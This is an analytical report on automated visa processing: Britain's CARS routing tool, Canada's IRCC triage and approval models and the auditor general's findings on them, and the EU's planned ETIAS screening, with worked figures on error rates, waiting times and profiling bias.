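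Several officers said they never looked at the routing result. But junior officers handle only non-complex applications, and a higher-grade officer whose queue contains only complex ones can guess the result. Under the 2023 guidance, higher-grade officers can also read the risk profiles, although they must not base their assessment on the routing. One manager thought CARS was fairer than the old colours because the result "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to", which suggests it still had some influence.

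Neal's report does not give refusal rates for complex and non-complex applications, which would be useful to compare. The rates would raise the same problem as Croydon's 2017 figures unless officers decided some applications without knowing their route.

The review rules improved. Managers or colleagues were supposed to review 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions, so officers who agreed with the routing were no longer exempt from review. Neal found that staff did fewer reviews when many new officers arrived. Sixteen of the 100 sampled applications had been reviewed, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews.

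### Unofficial lists and shortcuts

Staff also used rules of their own. At one centre, officers consulted a shared OneNote notebook that, in the inspectors' view, effectively contained risk profiles. Some entries involved characteristics protected by equality law, such as race or age, but nobody had assessed their effects. The inspectors also found a local rule requiring officers to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and could not establish a legal basis for it. In some cases, staff sent files from certain application centres to higher-grade officers even though the sorting tool had classed them as non-complex.

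An audit of CARS alone would miss all these rules. The same applicant could face different checks depending on which office received the file. Some of the lists may have existed because the official system was slow to accept new information. Intelligence staff said they had strong evidence for a new profile about one nationality at one application centre, but CARS managers rejected the profile as too narrow.

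Another shortcut applied to one nationality, for which the extra checks that CARS called for had created too much work. Managers let officers form a view first and skip the checks if they planned to refuse the application, but officers still had to send it for checking if they planned to grant it. A call to an employer can expose a false letter or confirm a true one, so calling only before a grant prevents some false grants but no false refusals.

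### Longer waits for complex applications

The routing affected how long people waited. The Home Office aimed to decide standard visit applications within 15 working days. Neal's report gives the results for 6,280 applications received on 1 November 2022. "Re-routed" means that a junior officer received the application as non-complex and passed it on as complex.

| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days | Still undecided on 31 December |
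|---|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 91.94% | 0.58% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50.38% | 1.62% |
| Re-routed | 529 | 29.87% | 4.16% |

The result for non-complex applications is overstated because it leaves out those that junior officers could not finish and re-routed. These made up roughly one in seven of the applications that CARS first marked non-complex. With them included, about 83% of the applications first marked non-complex met the target.

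Much of the delay came before anyone assessed the application. When inspectors visited Liverpool, officers were working on non-complex applications at day six and complex ones at day 15. The Home Office had too few officers trained to decide complex cases, so an application could wait more than a week longer if it was labelled complex. Re-routed applications waited in two queues. In Liverpool, staff received updated work lists only twice a day, so they did not assign re-routed files until the next morning.

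Applicants paid the same standard fee on every route. The Home Office's equality assessments had predicted little effect on service, but Neal's inspectors rejected that claim. Wrongly labelling a genuine applicant's case as complex can therefore harm her even if she gets her visa, because it may arrive too late for an event such as a wedding.

### CARS in 2026

When Neal published his report in April 2023, the Home Office (2023) replied that it had already carried out four of his five recommendations, including regular reviews of the risk profiles and an end to unofficial lists. That is the department's own account, and getting staff to stop using such lists is harder than changing a written policy. In new guidance that took effect the same month, the department dropped the word "interim" from the system's title but still told staff to enter the routing result in a field called "Change risk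 rating" and to give "outcome of streaming tool" as the reason.

In October 2024 a minister confirmed that CARS was still sorting visit applications and said that neither it nor the streaming tool used AI. The Home Office has also extended the method to other visas. Its *Complexity application routing solution* for students sorts applications into complex and non-complex groups. Its *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) for family reunion took effect in April 2025, and UK Visas and Immigration's *Complexity application routing solution (family)* (2025), for marriage and family visas, appeared the same month. There is no public sign that the Home Office has replaced CARS since then.

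*Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group, mostly covers other systems, including AI that summarises asylum interviews, estimates the age of asylum seekers and flags possible sham marriages. The tools in its published summary do not include CARS, and the report does not provide the missing evidence on whether visa routing affects refusals.

Chiusi found that officials routinely cited national security when they refused requests for information or removed details from documents. Secrecy is also a problem with CARS, because the Home Office has withheld parts of its routing guidance and a summary of the risk-profile criteria in Neal's report. Some secrecy is reasonable, since people could adjust their forms to avoid a published profile. But the Home Office could publish refusal rates, waiting times and re-routing rates for each group without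 revealing what the profiles contain.

The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions and said it plans to publish updated results from its tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*. Chiusi recommends a public register of government AI tools. CARS would not appear on that register if the Home Office could leave out anything it does not consider AI, even though CARS affects which officer reads an application and how long the applicant waits.

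## Canada's automated approvals: assessments and audits

Britain's CARS determines only which officer reads a visit application. Canada's visitor visa model also sorts applications, but it then approves eligibility for the most routine ones without an officer. IRCC has published an impact assessment of the model and a review of its method, and Canada's auditor general has examined a similar tool for sponsored spouses.

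### How the visitor visa model sorts an application

IRCC piloted the model on online applications from China in 2017 and put it into regular use in April 2018, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. It added applications from India later that year. In January 2022 it extended the approach to every visitor visa application from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022), so the Nairobi shopkeeper's application would now go through it.

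Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, reconstructed the triage steps from government documents and interviews with public servants. Rules written by officers first pick out applications with signs of ineligibility or inadmissibility, such as a criminal record, and applications that need another document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. These go directly to an officer.

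Learned rules then sort the remaining applications into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest applications, and the software approves their eligibility. Tiers 2 and 3 hold applications of medium and high complexity, and an officer assesses their eligibility in full. In every tier, an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision, and only an officer can refuse an application.

Travel history matters a great deal in this sorting. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of applicants whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. If the shopkeeper had visited her brother before and gone home on time, the software might approve her eligibility. If this were her first trip, an officer would more likely have to assess it.

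Officers can overturn an automatic approval, but IRCC tells them not to reassess eligibility in Tier 1 unless the admissibility check or the passport reveals new information. Nalbandian worries that this encourages complacency. Without such an instruction the model would save little or no time, but officers following it will rarely catch a wrong approval in their ordinary work, so a separate quality check has to do that. IRCC named a director general, a senior manager who had signed off the officers' rules, as the official decision-maker for every eligibility approval the software issues.

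### How IRCC built the model

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model's method in 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the review and compares it with IRCC's impact assessment.

The model is a decision tree, like Britain's old streaming tool, but software worked out its questions from past cases. According to Meurrens Law, the software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics to find those that reliably went with approval or refusal. Each path through the tree ends in a group of similar applications. The path becomes an if-then rule if officers had decided those applications consistently enough.

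The training data contained relatively few refusals, so a model could be accurate without learning to identify them. If officers had approved 90% of past applications, a decision tree that approved everyone would be right 90% of the time. IRCC's analysts therefore under-sampled the approvals, leaving many of them out so that refusals made up a larger share of the data.

Under-sampling also changes what the model's percentages mean. Suppose the analysts discarded approvals at random until half the remaining cases were refusals. A group with 5% refusals in that balanced data would have only about 0.6% in the real caseload. Elkan's formula for a change of base rate converts one percentage to the other. It is much safer to use here than for the gap between admitted and refused visitors, because the analysts themselves chose which cases to remove. Anyone who sets a cut-off for automatic approval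 needs to know which of the two percentages they are using.

Nalbandian writes that IRCC trained the models on applications approved from 2015 to 2017. She may have meant applications decided in those years, because a decision tree can't be trained to separate approvals from refusals without examples of both. Either way, refusals were a small minority in the training data, whereas IRCC refused 51% of visitor visa applications in the first nine months of 2025. Officers have become much stricter, or applications weaker, so a rule that predicted officers' decisions in 2017 may not predict them today.

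The National Research Council endorsed retraining the models every three months, which would help keep them current. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) mentions only one update to the Chinese and Indian models, in January 2022, so it is unclear how closely the department has followed that schedule. Frequent retraining also carries a risk, because once the software approves eligibility in Tier 1, it produces most new records of eligible Tier 1 applicants. A model retrained on those records would be learning partly from its own decisions, unless IRCC used only the cases that officers had assessed afresh.

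The reviewers also recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. IRCC kept the single tree because people can read its rules. An official who worked on the model told Nalbandian that the less transparent alternatives performed only slightly better.

The review is limited as evidence about today's system. It dates from 2018, before the model for applicants from the rest of the world and the 2019 federal directive on automated decisions. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the public record of both documents, warns that the review does not cover everything in that directive. The reviewers worked for the same government as IRCC. They studied how analysts built the model, but hardly looked at how officers behave once they have it.

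### The impact assessment

IRCC's assessment puts the model at level 2 of 4, meaning that its effects on people are moderate and reversible. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, and a formula turns the answers into scores. Das and colleagues point out that only nine of the risk questions ask for a longer explanation. IRCC reports that it has processes to test for bias and log officers' overrides, but many of the documents are not public. The assessment refers to a gender-based analysis but has little on whether nationality affects the results.

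Officers do not learn the model's rules or receive its analysis of an application, which should make it harder for them to defer to the model. It may also stop them from noticing a bad rule, so the staff who monitor the model have to find such rules without much help from the officers who read the files.

According to the assessment, the software is expected to have "little to no impact" on applicants' rights and freedoms, partly because it can only make favourable findings. This reasoning omits the effect on other applicants, who can lose time even without an automated refusal if the software speeds up some applications and officers take the rest later.

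### How often officers disagree with the model

IRCC uses a blind check to measure how often officers disagree with the model. Each day, it gives 10% of the Tier 1 applications to officers without telling them that the model has already found the applicants eligible. The officers assess these applications in full, and IRCC compares their findings with the model's. According to Nalbandian, the findings matched 99% of the time from the launch until 19 February 2020.

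This design is sound because an officer who doesn't know the model's answer can't simply copy it. The sample is also large enough to detect a change. If officers checked 2,000 applications in a month, a disagreement rate of 1% would produce about 20 disagreements, and usually between 11 and 29. If the rate doubled, the department would expect 40.

The significance of the 99% agreement rate depends on how many applications officers would have approved anyway. If they were approving 90% of all online applications from China, software that approved applications at random would have agreed with them on 90% of its approvals. The rate also covers only applications that the model approved, so it doesn't show how many equally simple ones the model sent to officers unnecessarily.

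Still, the figure helps estimate how officers would have decided the files that software takes over, which the invented caseload left open. In that example, software approved 50,000 clear files, and with 99% agreement officers would have refused only 500 of them. If all 500 were genuine visitors, automation would prevent 500 false refusals, saving $2.2 million at the earlier costs. If all 500 would have breached their visas, it would add 500 false grants, at a cost of $9 million. Either effect would be small compared with the $103.8 million cost of officers' errors on the whole caseload. The earlier table showed a bigger effect than Canada's rate implies because it assumed that officers would have refused between 3% and 9% of the clear files.

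The model probably makes little difference to accuracy on the simplest applications. It mainly saves officers time, and its overall effect on accuracy depends on how they use that time and how they treat the remaining applications.

The 99% agreement rate covers only the Chinese and Indian models in their first two years. IRCC says it still checks whether automated results match those of a full human review, but it gives no rate. Agreement between the officers and the model also does not show that either was right. Nalbandian reports that IRCC separately tracks whether admitted applicants break the rules. Those results, broken down by tier, would be more informative than the agreement rate because they would show how many people approved by the software overstayed.

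### What "87% faster" means

In a 2022 briefing to a parliamentary committee, IRCC said its system allowed non-complex applications to be "assessed for eligibility 87% faster". The figure covers only the eligibility step for non-complex applications, and IRCC did not explain in the briefing how it was measured.

The saving across a whole office could be much smaller. Suppose half of all applications are routine and take an officer five minutes each, while the other half take 15 minutes. If checking eligibility is half the work on a routine application, it takes up 2.5 of every 20 minutes that officers work. Cutting that time by 87% saves about 11% of officers' total time. If "87% faster" instead means working at 1.87 times the old speed, the saving is about 6%.

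The 87% might result from the blind check. If software did all the eligibility work on routine applications except the 10% that officers assess in full, officers would save 90% of that work, which is close to IRCC's figure. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the figure measures how much work the department moved to software rather than how much sooner applicants got visas.

An 11% saving would still be useful in an office with a long queue. But an applicant gets her decision sooner only if the eligibility check was causing the delay, and she may still have to wait for an officer to check admissibility. IRCC claims only that "some applicants" receive decisions more quickly, which is more plausible than a general cut in waiting times. The department spent about $15 million on all its advanced analytics over five years, mainly on salaries and on hardware and software for its databases.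 Without a separate figure for the visitor visa model, nobody can calculate the cost of each hour saved.

### The Auditor General on the spousal tool

In April 2021 IRCC introduced a similar tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner was sponsoring them for permanent residence. It divides the work between software and officers in the same way as the visitor visa model. By the end of October 2023 the department had finalised more than 63,500 applications that the tool had sorted, according to IRCC's *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023).

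The Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined this tool in a 2023 audit of permanent residence programmes. IRCC had done the checks the federal directive required before launch. It had assessed the tool's results, obtained a peer review, analysed effects by gender and other characteristics, and made a plan to verify that the tool reached the same decisions as an officer.

But the department had also promised that automation would shorten waits for everyone, because officers could spend the time saved on the harder applications. It did not monitor whether this happened. The auditors did their own comparison.

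| Who found the applicant eligible | Average time to a final decision | Finalised | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.7 months | 67% | 33% |
| An officer | 9.5 months | 51% | 49% |

The real gap is probably wider than two months, because the averages appear to cover only finalised applications, and a larger share of the applications handled by officers were still pending.

Harder applications would take longer even without software, so the table alone does not show that the tool slowed them down. The stronger evidence is that the department knew it was finalising automatically approved applications first to meet higher admission targets, while the others fell behind. It had no plan to reduce the difference.

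Because Canada sets admission targets, a faster tool could leave some people worse off. In 2022 the department could process 37,600 applications in this programme. It began the year with 34,687 waiting and received another 31,110, so more than 28,000 would still be waiting at the end of the year whatever the tool did. When the number of decisions is fixed, approving some people sooner means others wait longer. The average age of backlogged applications in the programme rose from 27 to 47 months during the year, but the tool can't be the main cause because backlogs also aged in programmes that didn't use it.

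Visitor visas have no annual limit of this kind, so time saved on simple applications can, in principle, shorten the wait for every applicant. The audit did not cover visitor visas, so its findings on waiting times may not apply to them.

The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Citizens of India and South Korea received automatic approvals at higher rates and got decisions faster than average. IRCC had not tracked processing times by citizenship, so it could not have noticed the differences in waiting times from its routine figures.

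IRCC replied that the tool does not put applications on hold or move routine ones forward. It said applications go to an officer for many reasons, including missing information, dependent children, and birth or marriage certificates from places whose documents its officers see less often. These are reasonable grounds for a closer look, and unfamiliar documents could explain much of the Haitian result even if no rule mentions Haiti. The auditors accepted that such applications might be more complex, but IRCC had not examined how much of the delay was due to complexity. It had also not moved enough staff to the applications that needed an officer.

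The reply about priority does not address the auditors' point either. Software can affect which applications are finished first without moving any of them forward in the queue. An application with one step already complete is easier to finish, so an office under pressure to meet a target has good reason to finish it first.

Christiane Fox, the deputy minister, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that automation benefits everyone because it frees officers for harder cases. "We just need to demonstrate that clearly," she said. IRCC promised to start monitoring the two groups by the end of January 2024, and to prepare a plan by April if extra staff could narrow the gap. In its *Responses to the OAG’s Report on Permanent Residents* (2024), from late February, IRCC still planned to move staff only after further analysis and said that equal waits were neither expected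 nor possible. In May it extended this kind of automation to spouses and partners who apply from abroad.

It would be better to compare waits for complex applications before and after the tool was introduced than to expect equal waits for all applications, since some may need more work. If complex applications took longer while routine ones got faster, the tool would have shortened some applicants' waits by lengthening others'.

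### Fraud flags and Chinook

The spousal tool makes favourable findings, but IRCC's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool looks for risk, so its output could easily prejudice an officer. To keep that output separate from the decision, the department uses the tool's fraud patterns only to help staff choose applications for verification and does not give the output directly to the deciding officer. IRCC also says the tool does not automatically put red flags on applicants' files.

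Suppose 5% of the applications that match a pattern contain forged documents, and verification catches 80% of the forgeries. About 1% of the applications that pass verification then contain a forgery. An officer who sees only the flag should put the risk of forgery at 5%, while one who also learns that the applicant's documents passed should put it at about 1%. The separation therefore works best if officers are told about both clean and bad results.

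As with Britain's risk profiles, bias can still affect who gets checked. If officers used to verify more documents from one country, the tool may learn to direct them to that country's applications again. IRCC could measure this by also verifying a small random sample of applications that match no pattern.

Chinook raises a different concern, because it leaves the whole decision to the officer but changes how she reads the application. Its spreadsheet shows many applications together and lets her carry out administrative steps for a batch at once. According to an affidavit that Meurrens Law describes, when she opens it she sees a warning that it "does not replace reviewing documents". The message also says that the refusal-note generator is for general refusals, and that she should write her own note if the standard text does not fit.

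Chinook uses no AI and makes no recommendations, as IRCC says, but a spreadsheet row leaves things out, and the fastest way to use it is to rely on the row alone. If the shopkeeper's row shows her bank balance but not the letter explaining a recent large deposit, an officer may refuse her over a question that the letter answers. A generator that offers standard wording then makes it easier to give a reason without opening the letter. Das and colleagues report lawyers' complaints that refusal reasons are generic and disconnected from the evidence. These shortcuts would produce such reasons, although officers also wrote poor reasons before they had Chinook.

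It is still unclear whether officers also read AI summaries of applications. IRCC's 2026 note lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses of AI, with no description of what the summaries cover.

### Extension to study permits

On 12 November 2025, IRCC released an impact assessment on the Open Government Portal for a model covering students in Canada who want to extend their study permits. Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) summarises the assessment. The model is another decision tree at impact level 2 and, like the others, may approve eligibility but not refuse anyone. IRCC's February 2026 list of key projects does not include it, so the department may not have been using it by then.

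The designers seem to have learned from earlier models. They excluded training data from before 2024 because Canada changed its student programme substantially around the start of that year. This keeps the model from learning outdated standards but leaves fewer past cases to train on, especially for nationalities with few students. IRCC plans to compare error rates between demographic groups as well as overall agreement with officers. Overall agreement can be 99% even when agreement for a small group is much lower. If a group makes up 2% of approvals and the model and officers disagree on 20% of that group's approvals, the group adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate.

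Immigration News Canada suggests that a mistake by the model would probably only delay an applicant it should have approved. But the model could also approve a student who does not meet the conditions. Extensions may still be safer to automate than first visas, because the department already has some record of how the student has behaved in Canada.

According to the assessment, the model builds on an automation project that IRCC discontinued. An explanation of why it did so would help other governments, since agencies usually publish much less about the tools they abandon than about those they launch.

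### Does a missing approval count against the applicant?

When the software does not approve the shopkeeper's eligibility, she gets the full assessment that every applicant used to get. IRCC trains officers not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse, and it told the public accounts committee that needing a manual review does not suggest anything adverse.

When the software does not approve an application, an officer often has some statistical reason to think it riskier than average. The visitor visa rules written by officers set applications aside partly because they show signs of ineligibility or inadmissibility. In the invented caseload, 10% of all applicants would breach their visas, compared with 18% of those the software did not approve.

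The officer's mistake would be to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software did not approve the shopkeeper because she had never travelled abroad, and that this fact raises her risk from 10% to 18%. If the officer takes the empty travel history into account and then treats the lack of automated approval as a further warning of the same strength, her estimate rises to 30%. With a refusal threshold of 20%, she would refuse the shopkeeper even though the risk is only 18%.

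Whether officers can make this mistake depends on what each IRCC tool shows them. Visitor visa officers do not receive the model's analysis, but they can presumably infer something from whether an application arrives with its eligibility already approved. For work permits, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a spreadsheet that shows officers the triage result for every application. According to their user manual, the groups are administrative and give no guidance on risk. But applications are sorted partly by known admissibility concerns, so officers have some reason to doubt the manual.

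In the 2021 spousal pilot, the software sorted applications into "green" and "standard" bins and produced reports for officers to use in deciding eligibility. IRCC deletes these reports after use, according to Meurrens Law. That makes it harder for an applicant or an auditor to find out what an officer saw before refusing an application.

The blind check provides some evidence that a missing approval does little harm on simple applications. Officers in that check assess Tier 1 files without knowing that the model approved them, and they still found 99% of the applicants eligible. If the lack of an approval made officers suspicious of everyone, they would probably have refused more applicants. But these were the easiest files, where a little suspicion would rarely change the result. Suspicion could matter much more for an applicant close to the threshold.

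Officers may also grow more suspicious once the simple applications have gone, and Canada's refusal rate makes this plausible. If the model approved a fifth of visitor visa applicants and officers refused almost none of those, an overall refusal rate of 51% would mean that officers refused about 64% of the rest. IRCC points out that officers still approve most non-routine applications for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer, but this does not establish whether officers have become more suspicious of people applying for visas from abroad.

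IRCC could test this by having separate officers assess a random sample of applications, including the simple ones, without the model. The department would then run the model's rules in the background to identify the files it would not have approved. If officers who work with the model refuse a larger share of these files than officers who work without it, the difference is the combined effect of knowing that the model did not approve a file and of seeing few easy cases.

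## Systems that decide without an officer

Canada's visitor visa model approves eligibility, but an officer must still finish the case. Software can complete the approval itself for some other permissions, mostly travel authorisations for people who need no visa. The United States, Canada and Australia already had such systems when the European Union was planning its own in 2016.

### Canada's travel authorisation

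When a British tourist applies for authorisation to fly to Toronto, software can approve her eligibility and admissibility and issue the authorisation, using rules that officers wrote. She fills in a short online form that collects basic, self-declared information, according to the *IRCC Minister Transition Binder 2025-05* (2025), a briefing for the immigration minister. A visitor visa, by contrast, requires biometrics and an officer's assessment of what the traveller intends to do.

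Canada's case system approves electronic travel authorization applications without an officer when they go smoothly. A Canadian official told parliamentarians that "all of the steps are automated", in testimony published by openparliament.ca, but officers review any application that the system does not approve. IRCC's *Manually processing electronic travel authorization applications* gives two reasons why an application may need review. Someone may need to work out whether the applicant is the same person as somebody already on record, or there may be derogatory information about the applicant.

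The Western Standard reported from IRCC's own evaluation that Canada rejected 104,839 of 11.5 million applicants, or 0.9%. IRCC says that its tools never refuse an application, so at least that many must have reached an officer. The actual number was presumably higher, because officers also approve some of the applications they review.

Another 38,788 people, about 0.34% of those approved, got an authorisation and were then refused entry at the border. Most of these refusals involved signs of serious criminality or misrepresentation. Better software might have denied some of these people an authorisation, but a border officer can question a traveller and search her luggage, while software can use only her answers and the databases. The figure also leaves out anyone who was admitted and then overstayed.

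IRCC's *Evaluation of the Electronic Travel Authorization (eTA) Program* (2022) covered the program from its launch in August 2015, excluding the effects of the pandemic. It found that the authorisation was appropriate for low-risk travellers and that the new requirement had not reduced travel to Canada. It also found two faults that would not be apparent from a high approval rate.

The first comes from typing. IRCC acknowledged in its response to the evaluation that a traveller who makes a mistake on the form may be approved and then be unable to board because her details don't match. If the mistake is in her passport number, the software has approved a passport she doesn't hold. The same mistake could stop a database check from finding a stolen passport. The evaluators recommended capturing passport details digitally, which would help with both problems.

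The second fault is a backlog of revalidations, in which officers re-examine authorisations that Canada has already issued. The department had expected fewer of these and had not funded the work properly. Software may approve an application in minutes, but if new information about the traveller arrives a year later, someone has to decide whether the approval should stand. Counting only the applications that officers did not handle initially would therefore overstate the labour saved.

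The evaluators also wanted more data sharing and new risk indicators to flag cases for officers. They warned that the department would have to consider its capacity and the effect on travellers, since every new indicator puts more people in a queue.

### Visas for Ukrainians

Canada's emergency travel measure for Ukrainians is unusual because it automated the full approval of some visas and work permits, not just travel authorisations. If a rule removed an application from this process, an officer took over and could still approve it, according to IRCC's *Automate the review of non-complex applications for Temporary Resident Visas* (2022).

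The department published an impact assessment and a peer review for the Ukrainian measure. It published neither for the much larger travel authorisation system, at least under the current rules, because the system predates the assessment requirement.

Ukrainian and Kenyan applications differed in the harm that each kind of error would do, not in how easily software could judge the applicants' bank statements. Refusing a person who is fleeing a war does her great harm, and Canada had less reason than usual to worry if a Ukrainian stayed longer than planned. Both facts raise the threshold for refusal, and an officer would rarely find enough evidence in a routine file to reach it. Little is lost, then, if software that can only approve applications doesn't predict whether these applicants will leave on time, though checks on crime and security still matter.

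### Whether software may refuse

New Zealand lets software refuse a travel authorisation, and the United States apparently does too, whereas Britain leaves refusals to a person.

Someone who is refused an American authorisation can still apply for a visa and put her case to a consular officer. The refusal therefore works like a referral, except that the applicant has to start again, pay another fee and wait for an appointment. If the software has confused her with somebody else, she may get her visa too late for her trip. In Canada, an officer would look at the problem before any refusal, and she would not need a second application.

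A country's refusal rate depends partly on whether it refuses flagged applicants automatically or sends them to officers. One country may automatically refuse 2% of applicants while another, with identical software and equally good databases, sends 2% to officers. The second country will report fewer refusals if its officers clear most of the people they see.

### How Europe's system is meant to work

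The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will cover visitors from 59 visa-free countries to 30 European countries. It was not operating at the start of December 2026. By August, the official website had dropped its late-2026 launch target without giving a new one, according to Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date*. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the delay was indefinite.

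Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has since told member states to expect ETIAS to launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*. The Commission will set the date once the necessary conditions are met. Poland reportedly expects the launch between April and June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. On 1 December, The Brussels Times' *EU plans new digital travel app to cut border queues, boost security* still described ETIAS as planned.

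The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets out the process in unusual detail. The steps below follow the text as amended in 2019. Later amendments have changed some details.

1. Software checks that the form is complete and the fee paid. It then opens a file and links it to any earlier application by the same person.
2. It compares the applicant's details with eight sources. These are ETIAS's own files, the EU's records of police and border alerts, border crossings, visas and asylum fingerprints, data from the police agency Europol, and two Interpol databases of travel documents. A match might be a stolen passport, a past overstay or an earlier visa refusal.
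3. It checks her answers to background questions and compares her details with a watchlist and a set of risk indicators.
4. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation and no person sees the application.
5. If something matches, the ETIAS Central Unit has up to 12 hours to check whether the data really correspond. If they don't, staff delete the false hit and the software issues the authorisation. An application whose only problem is a "yes" to a background question goes straight to the next step.
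6. If the match is real, or her identity is still in doubt, a national unit decides. It normally belongs to the country that supplied the data.

Frontex, the EU's border agency, runs the Central Unit, which has over 200 staff, according to its *ETIAS Central Unit*. In *ETIAS/EES*, Frontex expects software to approve about 97% of applications within minutes and people to review the other 3%. Kloss Tullius, in slides for an aviation conference, put the share processed within minutes at about 95%. If the remaining 5% went to staff, they would have two-thirds more cases to review than at 3%.

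ETIAS automates only approvals, because only a national unit may refuse an authorisation. How much discretion the unit's staff have depends on the match. EU rules require them to refuse if the passport appears in the EU's alert system as lost, stolen or invalid, or if the applicant is under an EU entry ban. For example, a traveller might report her passport lost in Madrid, find it in her suitcase and later apply with it. If nobody has withdrawn the report, the officer must refuse her application, even if the officer believes her.

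For most other matches, the unit assesses the risk and decides. It can ask for documents, which the applicant must send within 10 days, and as a last resort it can call her to an interview. If it does neither, it must decide within 96 hours of the application. The file has to record who assessed the risk and the reasons for the decision.

The deciding unit also consults other countries that supplied data about the applicant, and the rules for this can lead to both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A country that doesn't reply within 60 hours counts as having no objection, so a busy office could let through someone it meant to stop. But if any one country objects, the deciding unit must refuse. If three countries each wrongly and independently objected to 5% of harmless applicants, 14% of those applicants would face at least one objection. A national unit can, however, overrule Europol's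 opinion if it records its reasons.

### Profiles and watchlists

Most of the database checks look for existing records on the applicant or her passport. The risk indicators, by contrast, can select someone for resembling other people. A chapter of the regulation, *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, calls them profiling. The indicators may combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and occupation. An indicator may not be based only on sex or age, and none may use information that reveals race, religion, disability or certain other characteristics.

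Place of residence can indirectly reveal some of those characteristics. In *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the civil liberties group Statewatch reports that the board advising Frontex on fundamental rights gave the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. Statewatch also reports that the board listed nationality and city of residence as prohibited indicators because they can act as proxies for race. The regulation expressly allows both. Frontex will have to decide when a permitted indicator acts as a prohibited proxy, and it could test this only by examining whom each indicator selects.

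The EU will decide which risks to screen for partly from statistics on overstaying and refusals of entry. It will also use data on how often different groups are refused travel authorisations, which creates the feedback loop that critics saw in Britain's streaming tool. The Commission must review the risks every six months, but a review that relies on the same refusals would not break the loop.

The regulation forbids national units from deciding automatically on the basis of a risk indicator, so a person must assess each applicant individually. An officer could still read the hit as a warning and look harder for reasons to refuse, as officers may have done with Croydon's red files.

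Family members of EU citizens who have free-movement rights also need an authorisation, but the system is not allowed to check them for overstays or apply the indicators for illegal immigration to them.

The watchlist covers people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime, and people who authorities have reasonable grounds to believe will commit such crimes. An entry may contain as little as a surname, a phone number or an internet address. Before adding an entry, Europol or the member state must estimate how many more applications would need manual processing as a result. The check is sensible because an entry with only a common surname could match thousands of people.

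### Small error rates and millions of travellers

The false-match rate is the share of harmless applicants whom software wrongly links to a record or suspicion about someone else. Even a very low rate produces many wrong referrals, because almost all applicants are harmless.

The EU's Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings by non-EU visitors, can be used to estimate how rare serious threats are. UA.News' *Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas* reports nearly 230 million recorded entries and exits, and about 2,000 people refused entry as possible security threats. If half the records are entries, that is about one possible threat for every 57,500 entries. This is only a rough first estimate, because the count includes people who needed visas and leaves out threats that nobody noticed.

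Let b be the share of applicants who are real threats, s the share of those threats that the software catches, and f the false-match rate. Then:

share of referrals that are real threats = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose ETIAS receives 10 million applications in a year and one applicant in 50,000 is a real threat. Software that catches every real threat would then catch 200 people.

| False-match rate | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are real threats |
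|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 17% |

If software had a 1% false-match rate, only about one in 500 of its referrals would concern a real threat, though a vendor could truthfully say that it clears 99% of harmless travellers. For half of the referrals to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall to 0.002%, or one harmless traveller in 50,000.

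Searching more databases produces more false matches. ETIAS makes ten comparisons for each application, checking it against eight sources, the watchlist and the risk indicators. If each comparison wrongly matched 0.3% of harmless applicants, independently of the others, about 3% would have at least one false match. These false matches alone would account for the entire share of applications that Frontex expects people to review.

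The Central Unit could probably cope with that volume. Three per cent of 10 million is 300,000 cases, and at ten minutes each they would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year. Keeping those staff accurate would be harder. With a 1% false-match rate, a staff member who checks 50 referrals a day would see a real threat about once every ten working days, and may start clearing people out of habit. If staff instead become too cautious and wrongly confirm 2% of the false matches, 2,000 harmless people will go on to national units alongside the 200 real threats.

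A wrong referral delays most people by hours or days, but the delays fall repeatedly on the same people. A traveller who shares a name and birth date with a wanted person could trigger the same match whenever she applies, which makes the errors correlated. An authorisation lasts up to three years, so she would be delayed less often than if she needed one for every trip.

The Central Unit's check does much less to correct the risk indicators. If an indicator covers young men with a certain job from a certain city, staff can confirm that an applicant fits it, but they don't test whether the indicator predicts anything. Suppose it correctly matches 50,000 applicants, of whom 4% would overstay. The other 48,000 would be referred even though they would have gone home on time.

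Frontex says it will publish yearly figures on authorisations issued automatically, those issued after manual processing, and refusals. These figures may not show the false-match rate. When the Central Unit deletes a false hit, the software issues the authorisation automatically, so Frontex could count a wrongly referred traveller among the automatic approvals. Publishing a separate count of deleted hits for each database would avoid this problem.

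### Faults in the records

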